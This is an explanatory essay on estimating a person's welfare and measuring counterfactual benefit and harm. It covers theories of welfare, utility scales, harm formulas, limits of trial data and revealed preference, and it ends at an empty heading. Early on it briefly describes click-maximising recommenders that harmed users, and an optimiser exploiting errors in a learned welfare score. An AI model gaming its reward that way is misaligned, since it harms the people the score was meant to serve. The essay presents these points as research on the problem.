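# Estimating how much events benefit or harm a person, and comparing the result across people

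## What it means to estimate a person's welfare

Welfare, which many authors call "wellbeing", is how well a person's life is going for that person. Estimating someone's welfare means judging, from outside and on incomplete evidence, how well off they are, or how much better or worse off an event has left them. Doctors and parents make such judgements every day, mostly without numbers. Economists and psychologists have long tried to quantify them, and machine learning researchers took up the problem once software began making choices on people's behalf.

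The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "for that person" in the definition to separate welfare from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is good but not good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Welfare also differs from the things that usually produce it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of wealth, which people value only as a means to something else. A record of someone's income is therefore at best indirect evidence of how their life is going. One can estimate welfare over a whole life or a single evening, and the answer can be negative. For someone in terrible agony that will never end, life may be worse than no life at all.

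### Why an AI system would need such an estimate

A system that recommends videos has to rank them by some number, and the easiest numbers to collect are clicks and watch time. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that these often work against viewers' welfare. They said that some platforms had maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment, which addicted many users and left them worse off. They called for models of what people find pleasant and of how stimuli affect valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is), and for learned "wellbeing functions" that do not copy human cognitive biases. Such a function would take a description of a person's situation and return a number for how well off that person is.

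The agenda describes several difficulties. Short-term and long-term welfare often conflict, people forecast their own welfare badly, and they adapt to improvements until the benefit wears off. Another problem is specific to machines. If a neural network scores welfare and a second system works to raise that score, the second system has an incentive to find situations that the network scores wrongly. The estimate therefore has to be accurate in the unusual cases an optimiser would seek out, not just on average.

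The function is learned from data because nobody knows how to write it down. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data. The best-developed version is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. It normally assumes that people act nearly optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this a big limitation, since the person may still be learning how to get what they want. The assumption matters little if the aim is only to imitate people. But a system that should serve people better than they would serve themselves has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and their behaviour reflects both.

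Developers already ask deployed systems to distinguish what users want from what is good for them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists a user's immediate desires and wellbeing as separate considerations. It tells the model to give weight to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to care about other people in the conversation, such as the opposite party in a negotiation. Following these instructions requires at least a rough estimate of welfare. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes human flourishing as a technical target for AI research. It argues that user approval cannot stand in for flourishing because people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

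### Three theories of what makes a life go well

What the system should measure depends on what welfare is, and philosophers still disagree about that. Most sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, estimating a person's welfare means estimating how pleasant or unpleasant each moment is and adding up the results over time.

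The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine gives you whatever experiences you would value most, such as writing a great novel, and you never find out that none of it is real. An instrument that tracked only feelings would give life on the machine its highest possible reading. Many people would still refuse to plug in, because they want to write the novel, not just have the experience of writing it. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about things other than pleasure, so the reluctance is a useful habit and poor evidence about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one case, and that seems right, but the case shows what a perfect valence detector would miss if hedonism is false.

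Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. A desire is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied, so a desire to write a novel goes unsatisfied on the experience machine. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* gives the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A system would have recommended the drugs if it measured pleasantness, but not if it measured preferences.

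This approach suits machines because choices are easier to observe than feelings, but it has trouble with an example from Parfit. He imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure. Once addicted, you wake every morning with a very strong desire for it and suffer badly if you don't take it. Each dose satisfies that desire, so a running count of satisfied desires rises for as long as you live, yet almost nobody would conclude that you should start taking the drug.

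The usual revision gives priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, which for most people include not being an addict. This version has trouble with an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. A further revision counts what a person would want if fully informed. Each revision makes the theory more plausible but makes welfare harder to observe, since we can observe an addict's dose or the monk's decision, but not what the monk would have wanted had he known what gardening was like.

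Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician shows how they differ from desire theorists. Fully informed about her options, she develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she isn't suffering from some neurosis, the informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is the best life for her, and if she enjoys it, a hedonist may well agree. A list theorist would also consider whether her life includes goods such as mathematical knowledge and friendship.

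Under a list theory, evidence about a person's welfare comes from many sources. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes measures of how AI products affect people, covers happiness, physical and emotional health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. It combines questionnaires with existing records, such as data on healthcare use and civic participation. The standard objection to list theories is that they are élitist, because they can imply that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if they also enjoy or want it.

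Laukkonen and colleagues count four families of theories, because they treat perfectionism, the view that welfare lies in exercising human capacities well, as separate from the list theories. They decline to choose among the four and want users to decide for themselves what a system should promote, which is a sensible safeguard against paternalism. But the measurement problem remains. Freud's feelings and his preferences led to opposite recommendations, and a system that tracks both still needs a rule for which takes priority. A theory of welfare also doesn't settle what anyone may do about it, since one can hold both that the grass-counter is wasting her life and that nobody has the right to stop her.

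### Two meanings of "utility"

Much of the technical literature uses "utility" where a philosopher would write "welfare", and this causes mistakes. Bentham used "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Economists later used the word for the good produced, so that a person's utility meant that person's welfare.

Economists later gave "utility" a second, technical meaning. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure, and harder still to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which choices can reveal. A utility function in this sense is a set of numbers that represents a person's preferences, with one outcome getting a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. This definition doesn't mention welfare, so a utility function measures welfare only if some further argument connects the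 two. Broome's *Lessons from economics* describes two ways economists make the connection. They may believe that a person's good is the satisfaction of their preferences, or they may assume that people always prefer what is better for them. Either belief might be true. The first is the desire theory, with its examples of the addict and the monk, and the second is a claim about human psychology that would need testing.

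### What the numbers can and cannot carry

Even as a record of preferences, the numbers contain less information than they appear to. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales according to which changes to their numbers preserve what the numbers represent.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Mineral hardness, for example, can be renumbered in any way that still gives harder minerals higher numbers. An interval scale also allows comparisons of differences, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. Centigrade and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, and both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Centigrade is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant converts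 one interval scale into another.

Suppose a traveller prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home. An economist represents these preferences with the numbers 10, 4 and 2, which we can call *u*.

| Outcome | *u* | 3*u* + 5 | *u* squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Mountains | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Home | 2 | 11 | 4 |

All three columns put the outcomes in the same order, so they are equally good as ordinal records. Choices involving gambles give information beyond this order. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to the mountains and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the coast and a three-in-four chance of home. With the original numbers, the gamble has an average value of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, the same as the mountains. Tripling every number and adding 5 gives the gamble an average of ¼ × 35 + ¾ × 11 = 17, again the same as the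 mountains. In both columns the step from mountains to coast is three times the step from home to mountains, so the change preserves the ratio of differences. With the squared numbers, the gamble has an average value of 28 and the mountains have a value of 16, which wrongly predicts that the traveller would take the gamble.

The numbers 10, 4 and 2 need not be amounts of welfare, even up to a choice of zero and unit. The predictions would be the same if one kept the squared numbers and described the traveller as maximising the average of their square roots. Perhaps the traveller's welfare would be 100, 16 and 4, and the traveller dislikes taking risks with it. Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes, that the utility scale derived from gambles "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi held instead that these numbers express how much a person's various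 goals matter to that person. Broome thinks Harsanyi's argument relies on the everyday associations of the word "utility", but allows that a better defence of the same conclusion exists.

The free choice of unit is a bigger problem once there are two people. If one traveller's numbers are multiplied by a hundred and a companion's are left alone, neither person's preferences change, but the sum of their numbers does. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether anything could determine how many of one person's units equal one of the other's.

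### An evening with Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben live together, and a household assistant picks their entertainment for the evening. It can put on music or a film, suggest a game of cards, or leave them in silence. It can observe only what they do, how they look and what they say. It has no access to their feelings and no list of their preferences.

One evening the assistant puts on a film. Ana laughs a lot, Ben leaves halfway through, and both later tell the assistant they had a nice time. To work out how much its choice benefited or harmed each of them, the assistant needs answers to four questions.

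1. What happened? The assistant saw Ben leave the room. It may not know whether he was bored, tired or answering a call.
2. What would have happened otherwise? Had the assistant left them in silence, the two might have had a long talk, or gone to bed early, or quarrelled. Nobody observed that evening, yet the film helped or harmed them only in comparison with some such alternative.
3. How much does the difference matter to this person? Ana may have laughed at a film she would happily have swapped for cards, or it may have been the best part of her week.
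4. How does the effect on one person compare with the effect on the other? There is one living room, and if the film was good for Ana and bad for Ben, the assistant has to weigh a gain against a loss.

A mistake early in the list invalidates the steps after it. If Ben left the film to take a call, even a careful estimate of how much he disliked it has no basis.

The assistant's choice of what evidence to look at depends on the theory of welfare. Suppose Ben asks for a film whenever he has the choice and groans when Ana gets out the cards, but plays for hours, visibly cheerful, once they start. A desire theorist might favour the film because Ben asks for it, while a hedonist might favour the cards because he seems to enjoy them. A list theorist might also favour the cards, because Ben and Ana talk while they play, or might worry about the sleep they lose. If the assistant asks Ben, he will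 probably say that he doesn't mind.

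## Benefit and harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Judging the film by the evening Ben would otherwise have had applies what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the event. If Ben would have enjoyed a long talk with Ana in a silent living room, a film that merely bored him harmed him.

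The account can be used without a list of bad states. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a lottery winner who loses half the prize to a thief. The winner is still rich, but the theft did harm because the winner would otherwise have been richer. They call the account the most widely accepted definition of harm and turn it into formulas that an algorithm can use. Two kinds of case are problems for the account, and the formulas contain extra parts to deal with them.

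### A pre-empted poisoning and a gift withheld

Suppose a dinner guest poisons the host's wine, and the host dies within the hour. Another guest had brought the same poison and would have used it a minute later if the wine had still been clean. The host would have died that evening anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the poisoner did not harm the host, which hardly anyone will accept. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a version by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body.

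In the other kind of case, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him, whereas most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Bradley thought problems like these were serious enough to justify giving up the notion of harm altogether.

Richens and colleagues handle the gift of golf clubs by choosing a default action and measuring the benefit or harm of other actions against it. Normally the default is that people keep their own golf clubs, so keeping them does no harm, because no action does harm compared with itself. If a shop clerk has the clubs and the customer has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does harm. Similarly, a doctor who neglects to give a treatment that the guidelines require harms the patient,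 while a passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing only fails to benefit the patient.

They offer no general rule for choosing the default. They compare it to the control treatment in a clinical trial, which the researchers have to choose. The household assistant has at least two possible defaults: silence, which is what happens if it does nothing, and whatever Ana and Ben would have picked for themselves. If they would have picked cards, the same film could be a benefit compared with silence and a harm compared with cards. So we can't say how much the film helped Ben until someone chooses the default.

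Comparing with a default doesn't show the harm in the poisoning case, since the host dies under the default too. Richens and colleagues therefore consider only the action's direct effect on the victim. They ask what would have happened if the first guest had done nothing and the other guest had still left the wine alone, as they actually did. The host would have lived, so the poisoner directly harmed the host.

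This approach requires a choice between calculating direct harm and total harm. In one example, a thief takes one dollar from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking two. In another, a marksman shoots a captive dead to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and that the marksman did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by calculating direct harm for the thief and total harm for the marksman. They regard these as two different questions, each with a clear answer. That is reasonable, but anyone who picks the question after seeing the case can usually get the verdict they wanted.

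### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues raise this complaint about choosing routes. They propose that an action harms a person if the person ends up below a default utility (the level that person could reasonably expect) and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" here has a technical sense from Joseph Halpern's work on actual causation. The plain test for a cause is to remove it and see whether the effect goes away. Halpern's test also allows some of the other facts to be held fixed as they actually were. In the poisoning case, if we hold fixed that the other guest put nothing in the wine and remove the first guest's poison, the host lives. The first guest therefore caused the death, and since a dinner host can expect to survive the evening, the death was a harm. Batman's decision caused Robin to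 go without golf clubs, but Robin had no reason to expect them, so he is not below the default. If Robin had caddied for Batman for years and received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and the same decision would harm him. The definition also fits disagreements about tipping, since a waiter who gets no tip has a complaint in the United States but not in much of Europe.

The definition is most useful where people dispute what the alternatives were. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It is programmed to assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the vehicle. The car harmed Bob, because he is below the default of 1 and the swerve caused his injury. They reserve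 the term "strict harm" for cases where the alternative would have been no worse, so the manufacturer can reply that the swerve did no strict harm, since doing nothing would have injured Bob more. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. Adding that third option to the model makes the harm strict. The dispute therefore depends on whether alerting Bob was a real option, though the definition doesn't settle whether he would have steered clear.

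Each group has a counterexample to the other's account. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formulas of Richens and colleagues give a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a baseline, not a standard of good conduct, and that anyone asking what the drug did to the patient should compare it with no drug.

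Their own counterexample is a soldier drowning in a river while his officer watches. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier dead. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death and therefore as a harm.

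Both definitions require the user to judge what counts as the default, either an action or a utility. A default action is more convenient for estimating amounts because it leads to a definite outcome, which the user can subtract from the actual outcome.

### Formulas for benefit and harm

Let *a* be the action someone took, *d* the default action and *y* the outcome that followed. Let *z* stand for any outcome that *d* might have led to. U is the affected person's utility function. In slightly simplified form, Richens and colleagues define harm and benefit as follows, with each sum running over every possible *z*:

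harm = Σ P(*z* given *a* and *y*) × max{0, U(*d*, *z*) − U(*a*, *y*)}

benefit = Σ P(*z* given *a* and *y*) × max{0, U(*a*, *y*) − U(*d*, *z*)}

The probability in these formulas is the chance that *z* would have followed from the default, given what actually happened. The "max" counts losses only as harm and gains only as benefit, so they don't cancel out. To forecast an action's harm, one averages the harm over its possible outcomes. The formulas subtract utilities, so U must be at least an interval scale, and the result measures welfare only if U does. Researchers usually infer utilities from people's choices, which raises other difficulties.

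Their first theorem connects the two quantities to ordinary decision theory:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of *a* − expected utility of *d*

For any pair of outcomes, one of the two "max" terms is zero, so benefit minus harm is U(*a*, *y*) − U(*d*, *z*). Averaging this gives the right-hand side, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. The net effect of an action therefore depends only on the distribution of outcomes under each action separately, while how that effect divides into benefit and harm depends on which outcomes under *a* and *d* go together for each person.

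An example of theirs shows how much the pairing can matter. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive here too. Whether a patient would recover untreated, whether the patient resists treatment 1 and whether the patient is allergic to treatment 2 are independent of one another. Out of 100 patients, the results are these:

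| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

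Treatment 2 kills 20 patients but harms only 10, because the disease would have killed the other 10 anyway. Those 10 are cases of pre-emption, like the poisoned host. Someone who thinks the poisoner harmed the host should probably think the drug harmed all 20.

Richens and colleagues make an algorithm choose treatment 1 by subtracting a penalty from expected utility. The penalty is the expected harm multiplied by a number λ, which they call harm aversion. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. An algorithm with this penalty chooses an option with one extra unit of harm only if the option also brings at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

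Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In one thought experiment, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, whose return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return $80 to her, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however strong the penalty. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant that takes Alice's original investment as the default makes the $10 trade once λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12, and it never reduces her average return.

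### An experiment with drug doses

Richens and colleagues tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, to predict how much a patient's symptom score improves at each daily dose. They took that improvement as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. By this measure, the drug harms a patient if their symptoms end up worse than they would have been without it.

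Average improvement was largest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the recommended dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small gains in average improvement came with large proportional increases in harm. Lowering the dose enough to reduce the improvement by 0.2% halved the expected harm, and a reduction of 2% cut the harm by 90%.

The amounts of harm behind those percentages are tiny, although Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme harm. With the parameters they print, expected harm at 19.3 mg works out at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. Harm this small changes the dose by 2 mg only with a penalty of 100. The utility also leaves out side effects, a more usual reason to lower a dose of an antipsychotic. The model assumes that whatever else affects a patient's score would have affected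 it equally at a dose of zero. That assumption keeps the estimated harm small, and the trials cannot test it. The experiment shows that the calculation is feasible with a realistic model, but it is weak evidence that patients are currently getting harmful doses.

### Why no data set shows both outcomes

The effect of a drug on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without it. We can never observe this effect, because the same patient can't both take the drug and go without it at the same time. A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect by comparing the average outcomes of treated and untreated groups. Chance decides who receives the drug, so the groups are alike apart from the treatment. Experiments that randomly assign people to give up social media for a while estimate average effects on welfare in the same way. But we can learn little from the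 average about how many individuals gained and how many lost.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn work out how little. In an example that Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, take over from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, 49% of treated patients recover and 21% of untreated patients do. The average effect is 0.28. Two very different populations of 100 patients would produce exactly these results:

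| | Least possible harm | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21 | 0 |
| Recover only if treated | 28 | 49 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 21 |
| Recover neither way | 51 | 30 |

In both columns, 49 patients recover with treatment and 21 recover without it. The probability that the treatment benefits a patient is therefore between 0.28 and 0.49, and the probability that it harms a patient is between 0 and 0.21. Even a perfect trial with millions of participants would not narrow these ranges.

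The same reasoning applies to treatments 1 and 2. A trial of either would show 80% survival with treatment and 50% without, which fits any probability of harm from 0 to 0.2. Survival figures alone therefore cannot show that one treatment harms nobody and the other harms 10%. Doctors who favour treatment 1 rely on something else, such as seeing that patients on treatment 2 die of allergic reactions rather than the disease.

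Richens and colleagues accept that the true causal model is often unknown, and they suggest using the upper limit on harm instead. This ensures that the algorithm never does more harm than it allowed for. But here the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so the algorithm again treats them as equal. They also prove that any objective that depends only on outcomes will, in some environment, lead to a needlessly harmful action. The proof constructs environments in which every action leads to the same outcomes equally often but does different amounts of harm, so an objective based on outcomes scores them equally. Outcome data also can't show which action does less harm, so an algorithm that avoids the harm must get its causal model partly from assumptions.

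If doctors know each trial patient's age or blood type, they can calculate limits for each group and average them, which sometimes gives narrower limits. Dawid and Senn show that the limits narrow to a single value only if, in every group, at least one of the two options would give every patient the same outcome, which is rare.

A cross-over trial, in which the same person takes two drugs on different days in random order, comes closest to showing both outcomes. It also requires assuming that the person reacts in the same way on both days. Dawid and Senn cite a cross-over study of how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, in which the average over all subjects was a better guide to an individual than that individual's own measurements. The household assistant could likewise choose film or silence at random on many evenings. It would learn how films affect Ben's evenings on average, but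 not how tonight's film affected him.

Without randomisation, even the average effect is uncertain, because people who receive a treatment may differ beforehand from people who don't. Statisticians call this confounding, and it can reverse the sign of the apparent effect. In one of the hypothetical data sets that Dawid and Senn analyse, women choose whether to take the drug. Of those who take it, 27% recover, compared with 70% of those who don't, so the drug looks very harmful. Yet in the trial it raises recovery by 28 percentage points. The women who choose the drug are much sicker to begin with, and none of them would recover without it. An assistant that reads its own logs faces the same problem. If it tends to put on films when Ben is already tired and irritable, film evenings will go badly even if the films help him. Researchers can correct for confounding if they have measured everything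 that influences both the choice and the outcome, but they can't determine from the data whether they have.

### The dispute over combining trials with records of choice

Mueller and Pearl found that combining trial data with ordinary patient records can show how a treatment would affect people who would not have chosen it. The records cover patients who chose their own treatment, while a trial assigns treatment at random, regardless of what patients would have chosen.

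Among the women, for example, 70% choose the drug and 30% decline it. In the trial, 21% of untreated women recover. In the records, women who decline the drug and recover also make up 21% of all women. Women who would decline the drug therefore account for every recovery in the trial's untreated arm, so women who would choose it never recover without it. A similar calculation shows that women who would decline the drug would always recover if they took it. The drug therefore harms no woman and benefits 28% of them.

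The trial results for men are the same as those for women, but the records differ. Recovery is 70% both among men who take the drug and among men who decline it. The same subtractions imply that none of the men who decline the drug would recover if they took it. The drug benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. The trial alone allowed any rate of harm from 0% to 21%, and adding the records puts the rate at 0% for women and 21% for men.

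Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided", partly because of its assumptions. The subtraction works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of people, with the same tendency to choose the drug, and they think this is almost never true. They point to TARGET, an arthritis study made up of two trials with nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two trials still differed at the outset, and even patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in one trial than in the other. A trial and a set of hospital records will usually have less in common than those two trials did. The method also gives an exact answer only when the data happen to take certain values. With slightly different records, the same trial would show only that the probability of harm is between 0 and 0.12.

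Dawid and Senn's other objection would stand even if the data were perfect. Suppose a doctor gives harm three times the weight of benefit. For a man whose own inclination is unknown, the chance of benefit (0.49) is less than three times the chance of harm (0.21), so the doctor withholds the drug. If doctors treat all men this way, 21% recover, compared with 49% if every man gets the drug. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how the lower recovery rate could be the ethical choice. According to them, Mueller and Pearl hold that a doctor should ideally treat only patients who would recover with the drug and not without it. On this view, it is wasteful to treat someone whose outcome would be the same either way, and positively harmful to treat someone who would recover only if left untreated.

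Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, side with the critics. They favour interventionist harm, a definition Stensrud developed with Aaron Sarvet, under which a treatment does harm if it lowers the population's expected utility compared with standard care. A trial can measure this directly because the definition doesn't require comparing two outcomes for the same person.

The critics' rule seems right as a guide to what is good for the man with unknown inclinations. He has a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and 21% without it, so if he cares only about recovering he will want it. Tripling the weight of harm may reflect something about the doctor's responsibility, but it doesn't make the drug worse for the patient. The combined data are still useful because they show that men's inclinations predict how they will respond. If doctors give the drug to the men who want it and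 withhold it from those who don't, 70% recover. Dawid and Senn agree that observing a patient's inclination leads to better decisions, and their method would use that inclination like any other fact about the patient.

Defenders of counterfactual harm reply that responsibility sometimes does matter. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had argued against weighting harms and benefits unequally, using an example of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. If a life saved by the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by the other, one should choose the gun that kills more often, which is absurd. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. If the outcomes under the two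 decisions are independent, bail prevents a new arrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who gives more weight to damage done by the state may reasonably prefer release, although bail leads to slightly fewer arrests overall. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did.

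Imai and Koch had shown earlier that trial data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every possible population only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option. With just two options, any such utility ranks decisions exactly as some ordinary utility would. So when a harm-averse rule for two options is one that no ordinary utility can express, trial data alone will not always be enough to apply it.

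### Three tuberculosis options that form a cycle

Most of these examples compare two options. Sawant and Stensrud show that with a third option, comparisons of counterfactual harm can form a cycle. They rank six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and compare three hypothetical options.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average rank |
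|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), chance 1/6 | Still latent (4), chance 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), chance 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), chance 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), chance 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), chance 1/6 | 3.5 |

If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options have the same expected utility. The options can also be compared in pairs by counting only how many patients do better under each. Strong antibiotics are worse than no treatment only for patients whose disease would have stayed latent but instead becomes extensively resistant. That is between a third and a half of patients, so strong antibiotics are better for at least half. By the same reasoning, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But weak antibiotics turn latent disease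 into multidrug-resistant disease for between two thirds and five sixths of patients, who would do better with no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever another option benefits at least as many patients as it harms therefore goes from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to this rule counting patients while ignoring how much each gains or loses, so that escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. The cycle disappears under the formulas of Richens and colleagues, which weigh harm by size. By their theorem, size-weighted benefit minus size-weighted harm equals the difference in expected utility, which is zero for each of the three pairs, so the options tie. Adding a penalty for harm does not bring the cycle back. A doctor who demands extra benefit for every unit of harm will switch only when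 expected utility rises by enough to cover the penalty, and expected utility cannot rise at every step of a sequence that ends where it began.

Fixing the default also removes the cycle, even for a doctor who only counts patients. Each option then has a single score, the share of patients it benefits minus the share it harms compared with the default, and single scores always form a consistent ranking. But which option wins depends on the default. With no treatment as the default, strong antibiotics win or tie with no treatment. With strong antibiotics as the default, weak ones win or tie with strong ones, and with weak antibiotics as the default, no treatment wins. Koch and colleagues point out more generally that cycles can arise when people judge each pair on its own, but not when they judge every option against one fixed set of alternatives. The drawback is that the ranking of two options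 may change when a third joins or leaves the set.

So the objection works against counting harmed patients with a shifting default, but not against weighting harm by size and measuring it from a fixed default. The second method awkwardly favours the default whenever options tie on expected utility, however small the penalty for harm, because the default does no harm compared with itself. If the default is no treatment, the harm-averse doctor leaves the patient untreated and accepts a one-in-six chance of death within the year. If the default is strong antibiotics, the doctor prescribes them.

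Weighing harm by size also makes the ranking of treatments depend on the sizes chosen. When Sawant and Stensrud replace the ranks 1 to 6 with the utilities 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first, weak ones second and no treatment last. Using 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 instead reverses the ranking. Both sets of numbers put the six outcomes in the same order. They differ mainly in how bad it is to live with latent tuberculosis, which a doctor would have to find out from patients.

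## Inferring what an outcome is worth to someone from their choices

The formulas for benefit and harm need a number for how good each outcome is for the person affected, and in the tuberculosis example different numbers reversed the ranking of treatments. One way to estimate these numbers is from people's choices. A patient who puts up with months of side effects to clear a latent infection presumably thinks the infection is worse. Many economists trust choices more than what people say they prefer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that their answers can depend on how a question is worded.

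### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson called this approach revealed preference. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, we can infer that they prefer apples. With enough such choices, we can infer how they rank all the options. But choices can conflict, as when the shopper takes pears from the same stall the next day. No single ranking then fits both choices, unless the shopper is indifferent or has changed their mind.

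A choice reveals a preference only between options the person had and understood. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can. Using revealed preference also means assuming that people get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as an approximation but add that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

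Where the approximation holds, choices can support detailed estimates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had hardly varied, so the researchers couldn't observe what happened when it fell. Instead, they used the cars Danes bought and traded to infer what they wanted, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. "Better off" here means getting more of what people's purchases suggest they want.

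### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

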